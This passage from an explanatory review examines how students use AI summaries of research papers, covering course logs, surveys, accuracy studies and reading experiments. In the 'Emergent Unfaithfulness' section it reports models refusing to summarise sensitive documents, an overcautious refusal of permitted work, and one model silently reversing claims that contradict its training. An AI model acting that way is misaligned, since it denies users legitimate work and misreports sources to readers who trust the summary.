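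Five of the students gave interviews after the course. One, whose dyslexia made reading slow, found ChatGPT's breakdowns and examples very helpful. The same student also used it to get through courses that didn't matter to them, would "barely try to understand" those readings, and felt that two years of relying on AI for reading had weakened their ability to analyse. Another said that AI made reading more efficient but did not improve comprehension. Students can misjudge their own comprehension in either direction, and Fu and colleagues did not test it.

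The study has other limits. The students had to use a chatbot once they had chosen that format, so the logs can't show how often they would have used one otherwise. The researchers also left out three students who wrote only very short generic prompts or pasted in the same ones every time, so the class as a whole was probably less engaged than the published figures suggest. The logs also don't record whether students had the paper open in another window.

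### Whether instructors make a difference

In the first week, the instructor taught the 15 students how to write good prompts, and returned to the subject throughout the course. Some of the readings dealt with the risks of depending on AI. The students agreed that careful prompts worked better, but only 4 per cent of their prompts used any of the techniques they had learned.

*AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a survey in which University of Southern California researchers asked 1,000 US college students how they used AI when they needed help. Most used it for executive help, which means getting a quick answer with little effort, rather than instrumental help, which means clarifying concepts or building skills. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it in ways that helped them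 learn.

*USC Report on AI in Education Released*, an announcement from the university's own Institute for Creative Technologies, turns this into a causal claim that guidance from teachers "significantly increases" instrumental help. A survey of this kind can't establish that, because students who want to learn may choose courses with professors who give this guidance, or may remember the encouragement better. The logs can't prove the opposite either, because there was no comparison class without the advice, and the students might have written even lazier prompts without it.

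The two studies also involved different incentives. On the AI course, students received credit for submitting even a shallow log, and three quick prompts were usually enough. An exceptional reflection or creative use of AI could earn extra points. Encouragement may work better when the course also rewards students for understanding the reading, but the USC survey covered AI use in general and has no separate result for papers. A request for a summary could count as either kind of help, depending on whether the student wanted to avoid the paper or prepare to read it.

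### Summary reliance and deep reading among 608 students

*Generative AI summarization tools and deep reading comprehension among Chinese university students* (Bai, 2026) tested whether students who rely on summaries read less well. The 608 undergraduates, from three institutions in Changchun, in north-east China, rated six statements about their use of AI summaries from 1 to 5. One statement, about getting an AI summary of a long course reading "instead of reading the full text", clearly describes using summaries as a substitute. Another, about relying on summaries to grasp the main points, could also describe using them as previews.

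In supervised class sessions, the students had 25 minutes to read two passages of about 1,100 and 1,300 words and answer 20 questions. The passages came from general university course materials on unfamiliar topics, so they were closer to research papers than most school texts are, but still easier than papers. The questions tested inferential comprehension. For one, students had to decide which of two conflicting statements from different parts of a passage the author ultimately supported, and explain why. Full marks required evidence from both parts. A student who could do that would have a good chance of answering the third question about the amber glasses.

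Students who relied more on summaries tended to score lower, with a correlation (r) of −0.24. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures do not rise or fall together. Squaring −0.24 gives about 0.06, so summary reliance statistically accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Each additional point on the five-point scale of summary reliance was associated with a score about 3.4 marks lower out of 100, on average. This difference is modest, and many heavy users could still read well.

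Bai then examined whether elaborative processing could help explain the connection between summary reliance and test scores. Elaborative processing means working on a text's ideas while reading, for example by connecting them with existing knowledge or putting them into one's own words. The students reported how much they usually did this. Each extra point of summary reliance went with 0.31 points less elaborative processing, and each point less of elaborative processing went with about 10.1 fewer marks on the test. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.1 fewer marks for each extra point of summary reliance. Once the analysis took elaborative processing into account, summary reliance had no detectable connection of its own with the scores. This fits the levels-of-processing theory.

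The connection depended heavily on whether students enjoyed reading. The table shows the difference associated with one extra point of summary reliance at different levels of reading motivation, where low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Reading motivation | Elaborative processing | Test marks, through elaborative processing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.61 points less | 6.1 fewer |
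| Average | 0.31 points less | 3.1 fewer |
| High | 0.01 points less | 0.1 fewer |

The small differences in the bottom row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bai suggests that motivated readers may be more willing to make an effort even when a summary is available, or that they may check summaries against the original text. If they do check, many of them would be using summaries to preview papers, which would explain the lack of a clear difference. But the questionnaire had no question about what students did after reading a summary.

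### Why the correlation has more than one explanation

Bai's study was cross-sectional, meaning that it measured each student only once. Three quite different explanations would produce the same results:

1. Students who read summaries get less practice at thinking through a text, and so become worse at it.
2. Students who find it hard to understand texts get less out of thinking about them, do less of it and turn to summaries.
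3. Some students habitually think hard about what they read. They understand more and have less need of summaries, but the summaries themselves do neither good nor harm.

The analysis of elaborative processing fits all three explanations equally well, so researchers have to choose between them on other grounds. Bai found that summary reliance had a correlation of −0.41 with elaborative processing, which in turn had a correlation of 0.59 with test scores. If elaborative processing fully explains the connection between summary reliance and test scores, their correlation should be the product of these figures, −0.41 × 0.59, or −0.24, which is what Bai found. But the product is the same whether the path runs from summaries through elaborative processing to comprehension, as in the first explanation, or in the opposite direction, as in the second, or whether elaborative processing influences both,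 as in the third.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the Australian survey, international students and those who spoke another language at home used AI with their readings much more often than other students, and the language barrier is far more likely to have led to their chatbot use than to have resulted from it. Research on reminders also found that people with lower ability are more inclined to offload. Bai accepts that weaker readers may be drawn to summaries in the first place. The first two explanations could both be true if students who struggle with papers avoid them and then struggle more.

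The order of the tasks may also have inflated the correlation between elaborative processing and comprehension. Students took the reading test before describing their reading habits, so those who found the passages hard to understand might have been less likely to agree that they usually connect new ideas with what they know, even if their habits were no different from anyone else's.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same students at the start and end of a course and log their summary use in between. If heavy users started level with their classmates and finished behind them, it would be much harder to argue that they had chosen summaries because they were weak readers. They might still have been less motivated or had less time to study. Randomly assigning students to read summaries or papers would remove that doubt, as long as they kept to what they were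 assigned.

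## How accurate AI summaries of research papers are

Bai measured how much students relied on AI summaries, but what they lose by doing so also depends on how good the summaries are. A summary of a research paper can have four faults, and the table shows how each might look in a summary of the invented amber glasses study.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | "Wrist monitors confirmed that students fell asleep 11 minutes sooner." |
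| Omitted caveat | "Students reported falling asleep 11 minutes sooner", with nothing about the wrist monitors |
| Broadened claim | "Amber glasses help people fall asleep faster." |
| Wording no easier than the original | "Short-wavelength attenuation reduced self-reported sleep-onset latency." |

The best models now make few false statements about papers, but they still tend to omit details about methods. It is less clear whether they still state findings more broadly than the papers do, because the largest study of this problem tested models that are now old.

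### False statements

For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of 50 papers against the papers themselves. They found that the papers fully supported about 92 per cent of the statements and partly supported the rest.

Questions about methods are a harder test. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers in Johannesburg had four models answer a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers on whether a virus may cause breast cancer. They compared 75 of each model's written answers with those of three experts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements in these answers. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, made false statements in seven, including a claim that a study lacked appropriate controls. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one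 contradiction that was not in the papers, and GPT-5 reported two.

Those models were answering specific questions, whereas students often ask for a summary of the whole paper. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise the team's own paper, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. The researchers found eight errors, with at least one in every summary. Some were small, such as counting eight linguistic measures instead of seven, but two reversed a finding. GPT-5.4, for example, named the wrong model as the one closest to human writers. A test on one paper full of names and numbers can't establish a typical error rate, and the researchers were arguing that summarising remains unsolved.

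In their much larger main experiment, crowd workers rated human and AI summaries of novels, news, European laws, conference talks and research papers on a five-point scale. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on coherence. For research papers, the human summaries were news articles for general readers. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used software to check claims against the paper alone, these articles scored below the average AI summary. Their scores recovered once the check included outside sources, because journalists often add background that isn't in the paper. A student who only wants to know what a paper states may therefore be better off with the AI summary, but a newcomer may need the background.

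*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared short annotations of 15 papers by two people and three versions of ChatGPT. One assessor found no errors in 64 per cent of ChatGPT's annotations and 83 per cent of the human ones. A stricter assessor put the figures at 36 and 73 per cent. The ChatGPT figures combine GPT-5 with two much older models, so they are weak evidence of whether newer models are more accurate. GPT-5 described a paper on human papillomavirus instead of the assigned one on jaw disorders. The researchers had used one chat for all the papers, which may have contributed. Most students would notice a summary of the wrong paper, but they would find a reversed finding much harder to spot.

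Models can also misreport a paper because its claims conflict with their training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models have learned and the other contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99 per cent of the documents whose claims agreed with its training, but only 67 per cent of those whose claims contradicted it. On sensitive topics such as health misinformation, it often refused to summarise the document, which a student would at least notice. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without saying so in 47 per cent of the documents that contradicted its training.

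Few assigned papers resemble these documents, which averaged 264 words and often contained plainly false claims. The risk is greater in a course about discredited research, where students need to know what the original papers claimed, even where they were wrong.

### Omitted caveats

Omissions were much more common than false statements in the Johannesburg study. The researchers counted 67 omissions by GPT-5 and 68 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the experts' answers. Most were minor, and matching three experts at once is a demanding standard. In 62 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 also added accurate information that the experts had left out. But its omissions about methods were more serious. The models often failed to comment on sample size, and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information in the papers.

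GPT-5 also found more contradictions when it had less text to check. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions within the papers. GPT-5 found only one of them when the researchers gave it the full text, but 12 when they gave it just the relevant passages. This suggests that a student may get better answers by asking about a particular results paragraph than by uploading the whole paper and asking if anything is wrong with it. But the student would probably have to read the paper first to know which paragraph to choose.

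A chatbot may also miss caveats if it has read only the abstract, for example because the full paper is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared one model's ratings of how strongly different parts of papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model rated the result as stronger based on the abstract than on the discussion, where researchers usually explain their doubts. The test covered a small set of journals from one publisher and didn't involve writing summaries. Students can avoid the problem by uploading the full paper.

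### Claims broader than the paper's

The best-known study of AI summaries that broaden a paper's claims is Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025.

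They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without saying how many members they apply to, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in a study into something that happens generally. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT changed this to "does not significantly increase".
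- **Recommendations** tell readers what to do when the paper only reports what it found.

A summary counted as overgeneralising if it contained at least one of these and the original contained none. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, and left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

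The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of their summaries did. The accuracy prompt was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

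Three of these models did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But a later version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, drew broad conclusions in 40 summaries, compared with 20 abstracts that did so, so Claude may not have been as safe a choice as that result suggests.

For 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, and they exaggerate the difference when broad conclusions are common. In the table,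 ChatGPT-4o's odds with the simple prompt are more than seven times those of the abstracts (65/35 against 20/80), though it drew broad conclusions only about three times as often. The experts were also unusually careful summarisers, and university press offices might have done worse.

A change of tense isn't always a mistake. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes justified, and they did not assess whether the evidence supported the claims. The change in the coffee example would probably mislead few students, but the dulaglutide summary would be a problem in an essay on how well the drug works.

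Evidence about newer models is less direct. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generic scientific claims more highly than scientists or the public did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. A model that rates such claims highly could still summarise a paper carefully, but the result gives students little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

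### Wording no easier than the original

Students often ask for a summary because the paper is hard to read, but the summary can be just as hard. In *Not too long do read* (December 2025), Lyu and Ke had five open models write very short summaries of more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs, the abstracts averaged 16.2 and researchers' own short summaries 15.3, while the models' averages ranged from 18.1 to 23.8. All five models' summaries also scored as harder to read than the abstracts on five of the six other readability formulas, and four models' summaries did on the sixth.

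The AI summaries were harder to read partly because of their sentence length. The hardest to read, from OpenAI's gpt-oss, averaged 38 words per sentence, compared with 22 in the researchers' summaries. The models were also imitating five examples that researchers had written for other researchers, and Lyu and Ke had switched off the reasoning mode in three of the models. But in the study by Colder Carras and colleagues, ChatGPT's annotations were also harder to read than the human ones, and GPT-5's were the hardest.

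Students can ask a chatbot for simpler language, and Nelson found the AI summaries on bioRxiv easier to read than the abstract. But simplifying a sentence often means cutting its qualifications. For example, "Amber glasses help people fall asleep faster" is the easiest sentence to read in the table of faults and makes the broadest claim.

SciPak, the press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), summarises forthcoming papers in the association's journal, *Science*, for reporters. In December 2023 the team began a year-long test of whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could write in SciPak's style. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the team's conclusion that ChatGPT "did not meet SciPak's standards". According to Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, an interview with the SciPak writer Abigail Eisenstadt,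 ChatGPT could "transcribe" a study but failed to "translate" it by giving the context.

According to SciPak's white paper, quoted in *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, these findings apply only to ChatGPT Plus and SciPak's own style, and the test could not account for human bias. That second limitation is important because the writers were judging a tool that might replace them. The models are also old now. Students don't need summaries that meet a press office's standards, but they do need context, especially if they don't know why the researchers asked their question.

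### Which summaries readers trust

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested whether 69 people with machine learning expertise could recognise AI-written abstracts. For each paper they used the original abstract, a version edited by a model and one the model had written from the full paper. Participants couldn't reliably tell them apart, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity and trustworthiness and the fully AI-written ones lowest. Their beliefs about who had written an abstract also affected their ratings, and they generally preferred abstracts they thought a human had written.

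The model was Llama 3.1 8B, small even for its time, so a better one might have earned higher ratings. The ratings measure how trustworthy an abstract seems, not how accurate it is. Most participants had doctorates, and students would probably find it at least as hard to tell the versions apart.

Specialists did better in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026). They had to pick the expert's summary of research on a clinical question from a set of four, the other three of which were by older AI models. They were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Only reviewers who chose correctly mentioned correctness or AI mistakes as clues, which suggests that knowing the subject helps.

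### The checking problem

This is a problem for students because the readers best able to find a mistake in a summary already know the subject or have read the paper, as the translation student in South China had. Those readers need the summary least.

A student can catch a wrong sample size or test name by searching the paper, without understanding much of it. Errors in terminology can be harder to catch. GPT-5's output listed "selection bias" as a possible problem in six of Colder Carras and colleagues' 15 papers, but the correct term was publication bias. Both terms sound plausible, so a student would need to know the difference to correct the error.

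Students may not gain much by asking another chatbot to check the summary. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often accepted overstated or partly supported claims about a paper as fully supported, and were poor at noticing when a claim left out the paper's qualifications.

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that linked sources make the summaries much easier to check. Tools such as Gemini Notebook cite the uploaded document, so a student can compare a claim with the original passage in seconds instead of searching twenty pages for it. This should make false or overgeneralised claims easier to find, as long as the student opens the links and understands the passages.

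There is little evidence that students do, and the students in Fu and colleagues' logs seldom questioned the evidence in a reading. Researchers also take shortcuts. In *AI is at its heart and best a tool* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2026), the physicist Eunah Ah-Kim, who helped test how well six AI systems read specialist literature, says that many people cite papers without reading them.

Links are also much less useful for finding omissions, because a summary can't link to a passage it leaves out. A student who checked every sentence of the amber glasses summary would find that the paper supported them all. They might still come across the wrist monitor result, since it comes straight after the diary result in the original paragraph, but in a full-length paper the two could be several pages apart.

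## Experiments in which a summary replaces the text

Even a summary with no errors can teach a student less than the paper would. Researchers can measure the difference by giving some people the summary and others the original, then asking everyone the same questions, but few have done so. In the experiments by Kreijkes and colleagues and in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had a chatbot also had a text to study, so neither measures what students learn from a summary alone.

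### An early pilot

Ju (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Experimental Evidence on Negative Impact of Generative AI on Scientific Learning Outcomes*. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Ju recruited college-educated people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant worked through three passages of 631 to 1,347 words, adapted from journal articles and from the Graduate Record Examinations, a US admissions test for postgraduate courses. They had up to ten minutes for each passage and five more to answer five multiple-choice questions about it.

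The participants used a different method for each passage. They answered 66.7 per cent of the questions correctly when they wrote a summary unaided, 48.4 per cent when they had a chatbot write the summary, and 48.9 per cent when they asked a chatbot questions about the passage without having to write anything. Yet the AI-written summaries earned higher marks than the unaided ones for coverage, grammar and flow. A teacher who marked only the summaries would have wrongly thought that participants understood the passages better when they used AI to write them.

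It isn't clear how far the chatbot's summary replaced the passage. Ju describes these participants as relying entirely on AI, but they had the passage available and spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task. Ju doesn't report how much of that time they spent reading. The people who wrote their own summaries also had to think about what to include, which could have helped them. But Spirgel and Delaney found no evidence that writing a summary was better than studying a text again, so it seems more likely that the chatbot users read less.

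The reported participant numbers are also inconsistent. Ju reports 32 participants, who would have produced 96 sets of answers, but the results cover 135, as many as 45 people would produce. The percentages for race and highest degree also fit 45 people, while those for employment fit 34. After adjusting for background and the difficulty of the passage, Ju estimates the loss at 25.1 percentage points when AI wrote the summary and 12 points when participants questioned the chatbot. The 12-point loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

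Ju also concludes that native English speakers, better writers and people who knew the subject gained most from questioning the chatbot. The analysis uses 693 observations, about five times the number of tests participants took, and Ju does not explain where the extra ones came from. Ju called the experiment a pilot, and it is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

### Five passages and four AI tools

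*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a much clearer design. In March 2024 the researchers recruited 228 US residents aged 18 to 22 through Prolific. They excluded 33 who took an unusual amount of time or scored below 30 per cent on at least two quizzes, which left 195.

Everyone read five passages from official practice papers for the ACT, a US college admissions test. They read one passage with no AI and the other four with tools that ran on GPT-4, in random order:

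- **Summary:** participants read an AI summary and never saw the full passage.
- **Outline:** the full passage appeared under AI-written headings, in sections that participants could open and close.
- **Tutor:** the passage appeared beside a chatbot that answered any questions participants chose to ask.
- **Socratic chatbot:** the passage appeared beside a chatbot that discussed it with participants and questioned them about it.

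When they felt ready, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions without the passage. If a question referred to particular lines, they saw only those lines. The questions came from the ACT, so they covered the original passage whether or not the summary contained the answers. The experiment therefore directly tested the effect of reading a summary instead of the text, although the quoted lines may have helped summary readers a little.

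Before collecting data, Etkin and colleagues predicted that the tools would help people who scored below the median on the passage they read without AI, and harm everyone else. They also expected the summary to save time without affecting accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column follows from the group averages and sizes and is not in their paper.

| Condition | Low scorers (71) | High scorers (124) | Everyone (195) |
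|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44.9 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Summary | 55.4 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Outline | 60.0 | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| Tutor | 56.2 | 75.1 | 68.2 |
| Socratic chatbot | 63.0 | 76.3 | 71.5 |

At first sight, the main prediction held for all four tools. Low scorers gained about 10 points from reading the summary, and high scorers lost 16. Etkin and colleagues suggest that long passages distract weaker readers from the main theme, while stronger readers lose the detail and nuance that the summary leaves out.

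In the last column, participants overall scored about 6 points lower with the summary than with the passage, which is roughly 0.3 SD, or a little more than half a question on a ten-question quiz. The loss is modest, but the published statistics imply that it is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the other three tools, which kept the whole passage, participants averaged between 68 and 72 per cent, much the same as with no AI.

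Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, also found little difference in test scores when students kept the text. In the study, 273 undergraduates at the University of Maryland read six passages and then either reread them or studied them alongside a ChatGPT study guide.

### Why the low scorers seemed to improve

Etkin and colleagues used the quiz on the passage with no AI both to divide people into low and high scorers and as the baseline for measuring the tools. This creates a problem called regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time, because luck usually contributed to that score.

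A reader who usually gets seven questions out of ten right might find the passage with no AI dull, lose concentration, guess badly and get four. This puts them among the low scorers. On the next passage they get their usual seven, and whichever tool they are using appears to have raised their score by three. The reverse happens to someone who usually gets seven but gets nine on the passage with no AI. A tool that did nothing would therefore seem to help low scorers and harm high scorers, which is the pattern for all four tools in the table.

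Correcting for this requires estimating what each group would have scored on a second passage without AI. Etkin and colleagues did not include such a passage. The estimate below is not theirs. It combines their averages with an assumption about how consistently readers score from one passage to the next.

1. The average for everyone with no AI was 68.8 per cent. Low scorers were 23.9 points below this, and high scorers 13.7 points above it.
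2. Assume that scores on any two passages have a correlation of 0.4 and a similar spread. On a second passage, each group would then keep about 40 per cent of its distance from the average.
3. Low scorers would be 9.6 points below average, at about 59 per cent, and high scorers 5.5 points above it, at about 74 per cent.

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score on a second passage with no AI | 59 | 74 |
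| Actual score with the summary | 55 | 67 |
| Estimated effect of the summary | −4 | −8 |

With this correction, low scorers appear to do slightly worse with the summary than with the passage, rather than better, and the loss for high scorers shrinks by half.

The result depends on the assumed correlation. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible because it would reduce the gap between the two groups from 37.6 points to about 15 on a second passage, which is within the range of 11 to 19 points found with the four tools. But the tools could also have narrowed the gap by helping weaker readers more, in which case the true correlation would be higher than 0.4. If it were above about 0.56, the calculation would show that the summary slightly helped low scorers.

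Comparing the tools with one another avoids this assumption, because regression to the mean affects all of them alike. Low scorers did worse with the summary than with any of the three tools that kept the passage, but the gap between the summary and the tutor was less than a point. High scorers also did worst with the summary, by at least 6 points. So the evidence of harm is strong for high scorers and much weaker for low scorers, and there is little reason to think that the summary helped either group.

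Etkin and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.785 between people's scores with no AI and the average effect of the tools on them. This is not strong evidence that weaker readers benefit more, because the effect is the score with a tool minus the score with no AI. Someone who did unusually badly on the no-AI quiz therefore appears to benefit more. If scores on different passages have a correlation of 0.4, a figure of about −0.7 would appear even if no tool had any effect.

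### Grouping readers by earlier admissions tests

Etkin and colleagues also divided people by their scores on the SAT, another US admissions test, after converting ACT scores to the same scale. Participants had taken these tests one to five years earlier, so an unluckily low score on the passage without AI could not put anyone in the lower group. Another 53 people had taken neither test.

| Group | No AI | Summary | Difference |
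|---|---|---|---|
| Lower SAT score (71) | 66.2 | 61.5 | −4.7 |
| Neither test (53) | 62.1 | 56.8 | −5.3 |
| Higher SAT score (71) | 76.5 | 67.6 | −8.9 |

The apparent benefit to weaker readers no longer appears. All three groups scored lower with the summary, by amounts close to the estimates from the corrected calculation. The drop was statistically significant only among people with higher SAT scores (d = 0.35). Etkin and colleagues conclude that the summary consistently harmed stronger readers but had no significant effect on the others.

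These results do not show that weaker readers are safe with summaries. The loss was significant in only one group, but the two groups' losses differed by only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Even the lower group tended to have SAT scores above the national average, so these were not especially weak readers. The argument for summaries is that they should most help students who are overwhelmed by the original, and this experiment probably included few of them.

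The Socratic chatbot was the only tool that significantly helped people with lower SAT scores (d = 0.26). It also helped those who had taken neither test (d = 0.34). Etkin and colleagues required people to use the chatbot but let them ignore the tutor. People who spent longer with the chatbot tended to improve slightly more.

This is the experiment that Al-Refai and colleagues cite about skilled readers. Its finding holds when readers are grouped by SAT score, but the loss is about 9 points instead of 16.

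The result could be better or worse with research papers than with ACT passages. A summary of a paper has to leave out far more, including much of the evidence, so its readers might lose more than 6 points. But these participants understood the original passages fairly well, scoring 68.8 per cent on average. A second-year student who can't follow a methods section might do better with the summary than with the paper. Etkin and colleagues tested people straight after reading, so they could not tell whether the difference would grow or shrink over the following weeks.

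The researchers found nothing that looked invented when they reviewed the AI's output, so omissions probably did more harm than false statements. Newer models might write better summaries than GPT-4 did in 2024, and may choose better what to leave out, but they would still have to omit some of the text.

### Easier wording without the cuts

A summary usually rewords a text as well as shortening it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of easier wording alone. The Google researchers used the company's Gemini models to simplify 31 short extracts while keeping as much of the information as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 US adults with no background in the subject to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each extract.

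People who read the simplified versions got 48.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 44.3 per cent for readers of the originals. The gain was much larger for extracts from biomedical research articles, at 14.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 9 to 21). The overall advantage was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text while answering.

The largest improvement on any question, 38 points, came from an extract about a lung disease. The original describes "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while the simplified version explains that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. The simplified version is longer than the original because it defines terms instead of cutting them. Another of the three largest gains, 28 points, was on a question about how researchers had measured a drug's effects on mice.

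This is good evidence that unfamiliar wording stops newcomers from understanding research, and that a model can partly remove that obstacle. It doesn't show that a summary would do the same. A student could get this benefit without losing the paper's evidence by asking a chatbot to reword one difficult paragraph at a time. Guidroz and colleagues imagine a similar use, in which readers highlight a difficult passage on a web page and see a simpler version in context.

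The biomedical result comes from only ten questions about five extracts, and the participants had no particular wish to learn the material. They were paid to take part and got fewer than half of the questions right, so some may have rushed. Readers' confidence also rose in more subjects than their accuracy did, so a student may feel that a simplified text has helped when it has made little difference.

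*From complexity to clarity* (2024) also found an advantage for simpler text. People who read simple GPT-written texts understood the science better, and summarised it more accurately, than those who read complex texts from the journal *PNAS*. But language models scored the summaries for accuracy, and might have given higher scores to wording that resembled their own.

Readers who could have managed the originals may learn less from a summary. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments in which people researched a topic and then gave advice about it. In one, 1,979 people received the same search results, some as linked websites and others as a ChatGPT-style summary. According to the article, the summaries led to shallower knowledge, which fits the idea that people learn by combining information themselves. However, websites offering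 practical advice are much easier to read than research papers, and the quality of someone's advice is only an indirect measure of what they understood.

### AI summaries compared with human-written ones

Three other studies seem more favourable to AI summaries, but they compare them with human-written summaries instead of a full text. Their results can help a student choose between two summaries but can't show what either leaves out, because nobody in the comparison group read a longer original.

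Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested what people remembered about historical events. In the first of two experiments, 193 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike in either a blog post adapted from one by experts or a ChatGPT summary of about 500 words. Those who read the ChatGPT version answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). But the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers in advance and told it to include the information needed to answer them. They acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI, since the blog's writers did not know the questions.

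Their second experiment was fairer. About 1,900 people read about the same strike and a student protest movement, either in ChatGPT summaries or in Wikipedia articles edited to a similar length. This time, the researchers wrote the questions after the texts, with ChatGPT's help, and asked about facts that appeared in every version. Readers of the AI summaries again scored higher, by 0.48 SD. The advantage held at every level of education and whether or not readers knew that AI had written the text. Karell and colleagues suspect that clearer writing explains it, as the AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles.

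Asking only questions that readers could answer from any of the texts is sensible for comparing styles of writing, but it means that a summary's omissions can't lower its readers' scores. In the invented sleep study, readers would be asked how much sooner the students reported falling asleep, but not what the wrist monitors showed. The questions also tested facts immediately after reading, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well readers could draw inferences from what they read.

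In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) used material closer to research papers. They asked 50 people without medical training to read summaries of six Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. For the first three reviews, participants read a plain-language summary by the review's authors or editors. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary adapted to those questions. Participants averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions about the chatbot's summaries, compared with 9.03 for the expert ones.

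That improvement could have several causes. Participants had spent extra time discussing the review before they read the chatbot's summary. They always read the expert summaries first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the others. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage completed the other two, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to work with a chatbot. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human-written summaries led to better comprehension than AI-written ones, even though readers rated the two similarly.

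The questions came from the material in the plain-language summaries, and medical annotators deliberately left out details of methods. That is reasonable for patients, who mostly need to know what a review found, but students who have to judge the evidence would need a different test. Participants' ratings of the summaries were unrelated to how much they understood, so a student's satisfaction with a summary is poor evidence that it helped them understand.

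*Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026), an undergraduate project at the University of California, Riverside, added a delayed test. Students on a business course were randomly assigned to read a ChatGPT summary, listen to an AI-generated podcast or read a human-written summary. Johal matched the three as closely as possible for length and content. Among the 101 students who finished, scores on the first quiz did not differ significantly between the groups. About four hours later, the average score had risen by 1.00 point in the ChatGPT summary group and 0.36 in the podcast group, and had fallen by 0.38 in the human-written summary group.

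People don't normally remember more after four hours than they did at the start. Johal found that some questions on the second quiz were easier, which could explain why scores rose overall, but not why the groups' scores changed differently. Part of the difference may be regression to the mean again, because the students who read the AI text started with the lowest average, 6.49 compared with 7.31 for the human-written text. By the second quiz they were ahead by only about half a point. Their advantage remained statistically significant after Johal adjusted for the first score, but a result from one small class after four hours is weak evidence for using AI summaries to study for an exam several weeks away.

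## Experiments in which students have both the text and an AI assistant

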